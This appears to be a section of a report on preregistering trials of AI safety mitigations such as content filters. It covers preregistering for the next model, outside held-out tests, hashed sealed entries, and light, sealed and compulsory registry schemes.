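A company might replace a model before the trial of its filter ends, so if the registered plan names one model version, the result could be out of date when it appears. The team can instead register a rule for choosing the version, such as whichever one has the most users on 1 February. If the team repeats the trial on a new model, it can copy most of the earlier registration.

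Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the fast pace of model releases to make p-hacking harder. Researchers develop an experiment on current models, register it with a list of the kinds of model that qualify, and run the final test on the first such model released afterwards. They can't adjust the experiment to suit that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register it.

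Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two days, which was true about 50% of the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies, and counted a false finding when a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. In 32 of 44 cases (73%), a combination that gave a false finding on one model didn't give one on the next. The same was true in 17 of 23 cases (74%) in the other task, detecting AI-written text.

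As a baseline, 44 of all 184 usable results (24%) in the calorie task crossed the threshold. Combinations that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next model 27% of the time, so choosing one that had "worked" gave almost no advantage. This is the expected result if the first finding was mostly luck. It is weaker evidence about prompts that someone has carefully designed to mislead many models.

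Real effects replicated on a different model about as often as on the same model. The average wait for the next model was only 14.5 days across all four companies, but the release dates in the paper imply about four weeks for Anthropic's models alone.

The method is less suitable for measuring one mitigation on one product. If a filter works on the current model and fails on the next, the first result may have been inflated, or the filter may be less useful with the new model. A retest on fresh prompts with the same model would distinguish these explanations.

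### Running the experiment before registering it

A team can run its trial in secret and register it afterwards as a plan. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection hasn't begun and a history of the pilot work. A team can lie in both, but it then has to keep its logs consistent with the lie and rely on colleagues not to object.

Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders comment on the plan as a stronger check. If a reviewer asks for even a minor change, such as 200 extra prompts or a different way to count refusals, any results the team already has will no longer match the plan.

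An outside body can also write and hold the test prompts, and run the trial only after it has accepted the team's plan and forecast. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, describes a similar arrangement in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. A regulator sees a developer's own test results and builds a wider set of tests. The developer can't run these tests but has to predict whether the model will succeed at each one. If its predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new conditions, and the regulator could ask for more testing before release.

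Chan isn't sure that this is worth doing. A developer could run more tests instead of making predictions, and prediction might be so hard that everyone does badly. The first doubt matters less for a mitigation trial, because the trial will take place anyway and adding a forecast takes a few minutes. Readers can check whether the team knows anything useful by comparing its forecast with a simple rule, such as assuming that the effect in use will equal the effect in the test.

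A held-out test loses its value once the prompts leak, and the outside body may not know what real users ask. Testing on future traffic avoids both problems. On 11 January, nobody at the company in the worked example could have run the filter on users' February conversations. The team could practise on January's conversations, but an improvement that carries over to the next month's users is real. However, only the company can see the traffic, so outsiders have to trust its count or send an auditor.

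### Sealed entries for secrets and dangerous details

A public plan might reveal an unreleased product or teach attackers how a filter works. A company can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, also called a hash. A standard program turns the file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. The company publishes the string in January and the plan in June, and anyone can run the same program on the plan to check that it hasn't changed. (The company should add some random characters to the file first, or an outsider could guess at the contents of a short plan and test each guess.)

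A fingerprint proves only that a trial plan existed by a certain date. A company could seal three plans that forecast effects of 20%, 40% and 60%, and later open only the one that matched the result. To prevent this, the registry should number every sealed plan, set a date for opening it, and list any that are still sealed after that date.

Some plans may never be safe to publish. In that case a trusted third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, could hold the full entry. It would check whether the company followed the plan and publish the size of the effect without the details. This works only if the third party sees every entry and can publish its verdict without the company's permission.

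Scher raises two further problems that dangerous research poses for a registry. If the registry leaves it out, a newcomer might notice the gaps and work out what is missing. If a team registers an experiment and then publishes nothing, the missing publication may also be a clue. Scher admits that the first argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of a field. Sealed entries reduce both problems if they have broad titles and ordinary commercial trials use them too, because a sealed entry would then not stand out.

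The technology is simple, but hardly anyone uses it for this purpose. *PRML*, a developer's funding request on Manifund, proposes a file format that would make such commitments easy to check. The developer, who has an interest in showing demand, says that a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares setting criteria in advance with preregistration. But the developer also acknowledges that adoption of such a tool is close to zero.

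### Light, sealed and compulsory schemes

| | Light | Sealed | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Teams choose to post plans and results on an existing public site | Teams publish fingerprints, and a third party holds the plans | A regulator requires an entry and a result for certain trials |
| Main cost | The team's time | The team's time, plus staff and security at the third party | All of these, plus inspectors, legal disputes and penalties |
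| Problem it solves best | Choices made after seeing the data | Secrets and dangerous details | Missing trials and missing results |
| Problem that remains | Companies can leave out trials they expect to go badly | Readers have to trust the third party, and companies can still stay away | Companies may call a trial a pilot to avoid the rule |

A company could start a light registration scheme immediately, and even that would help its own staff, who otherwise tend to remember mostly the mitigations that worked. A sealed scheme makes sense for trials of filters against weapons or cyberattacks, because the details could help an attacker. It costs more, but only a minority of trials would need it.

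A compulsory scheme is worthwhile mainly when a company relies on a mitigation to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it. If such a mitigation failed in a trial that nobody reported, the public could be seriously harmed. But a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it, as the uncollected fines for unreported drug trials suggest.

The hardest part of writing such a law would be defining a trial, because engineers test things constantly and could call almost any test a pilot. A regulator could avoid this problem by letting companies run any test without registering it, but requiring that any effect of a mitigation they cite as a reason for releasing a model come from a registered trial. Medical journals did something similar when they announced that they would publish only registered trials. This rule would give a company a reason to register before it knew the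 result, because it couldn't cite an unregistered success. The company would also have to list its earlier registered trials of the same mitigation. Otherwise, it could keep registering new trials until one succeeded and cite only that one.
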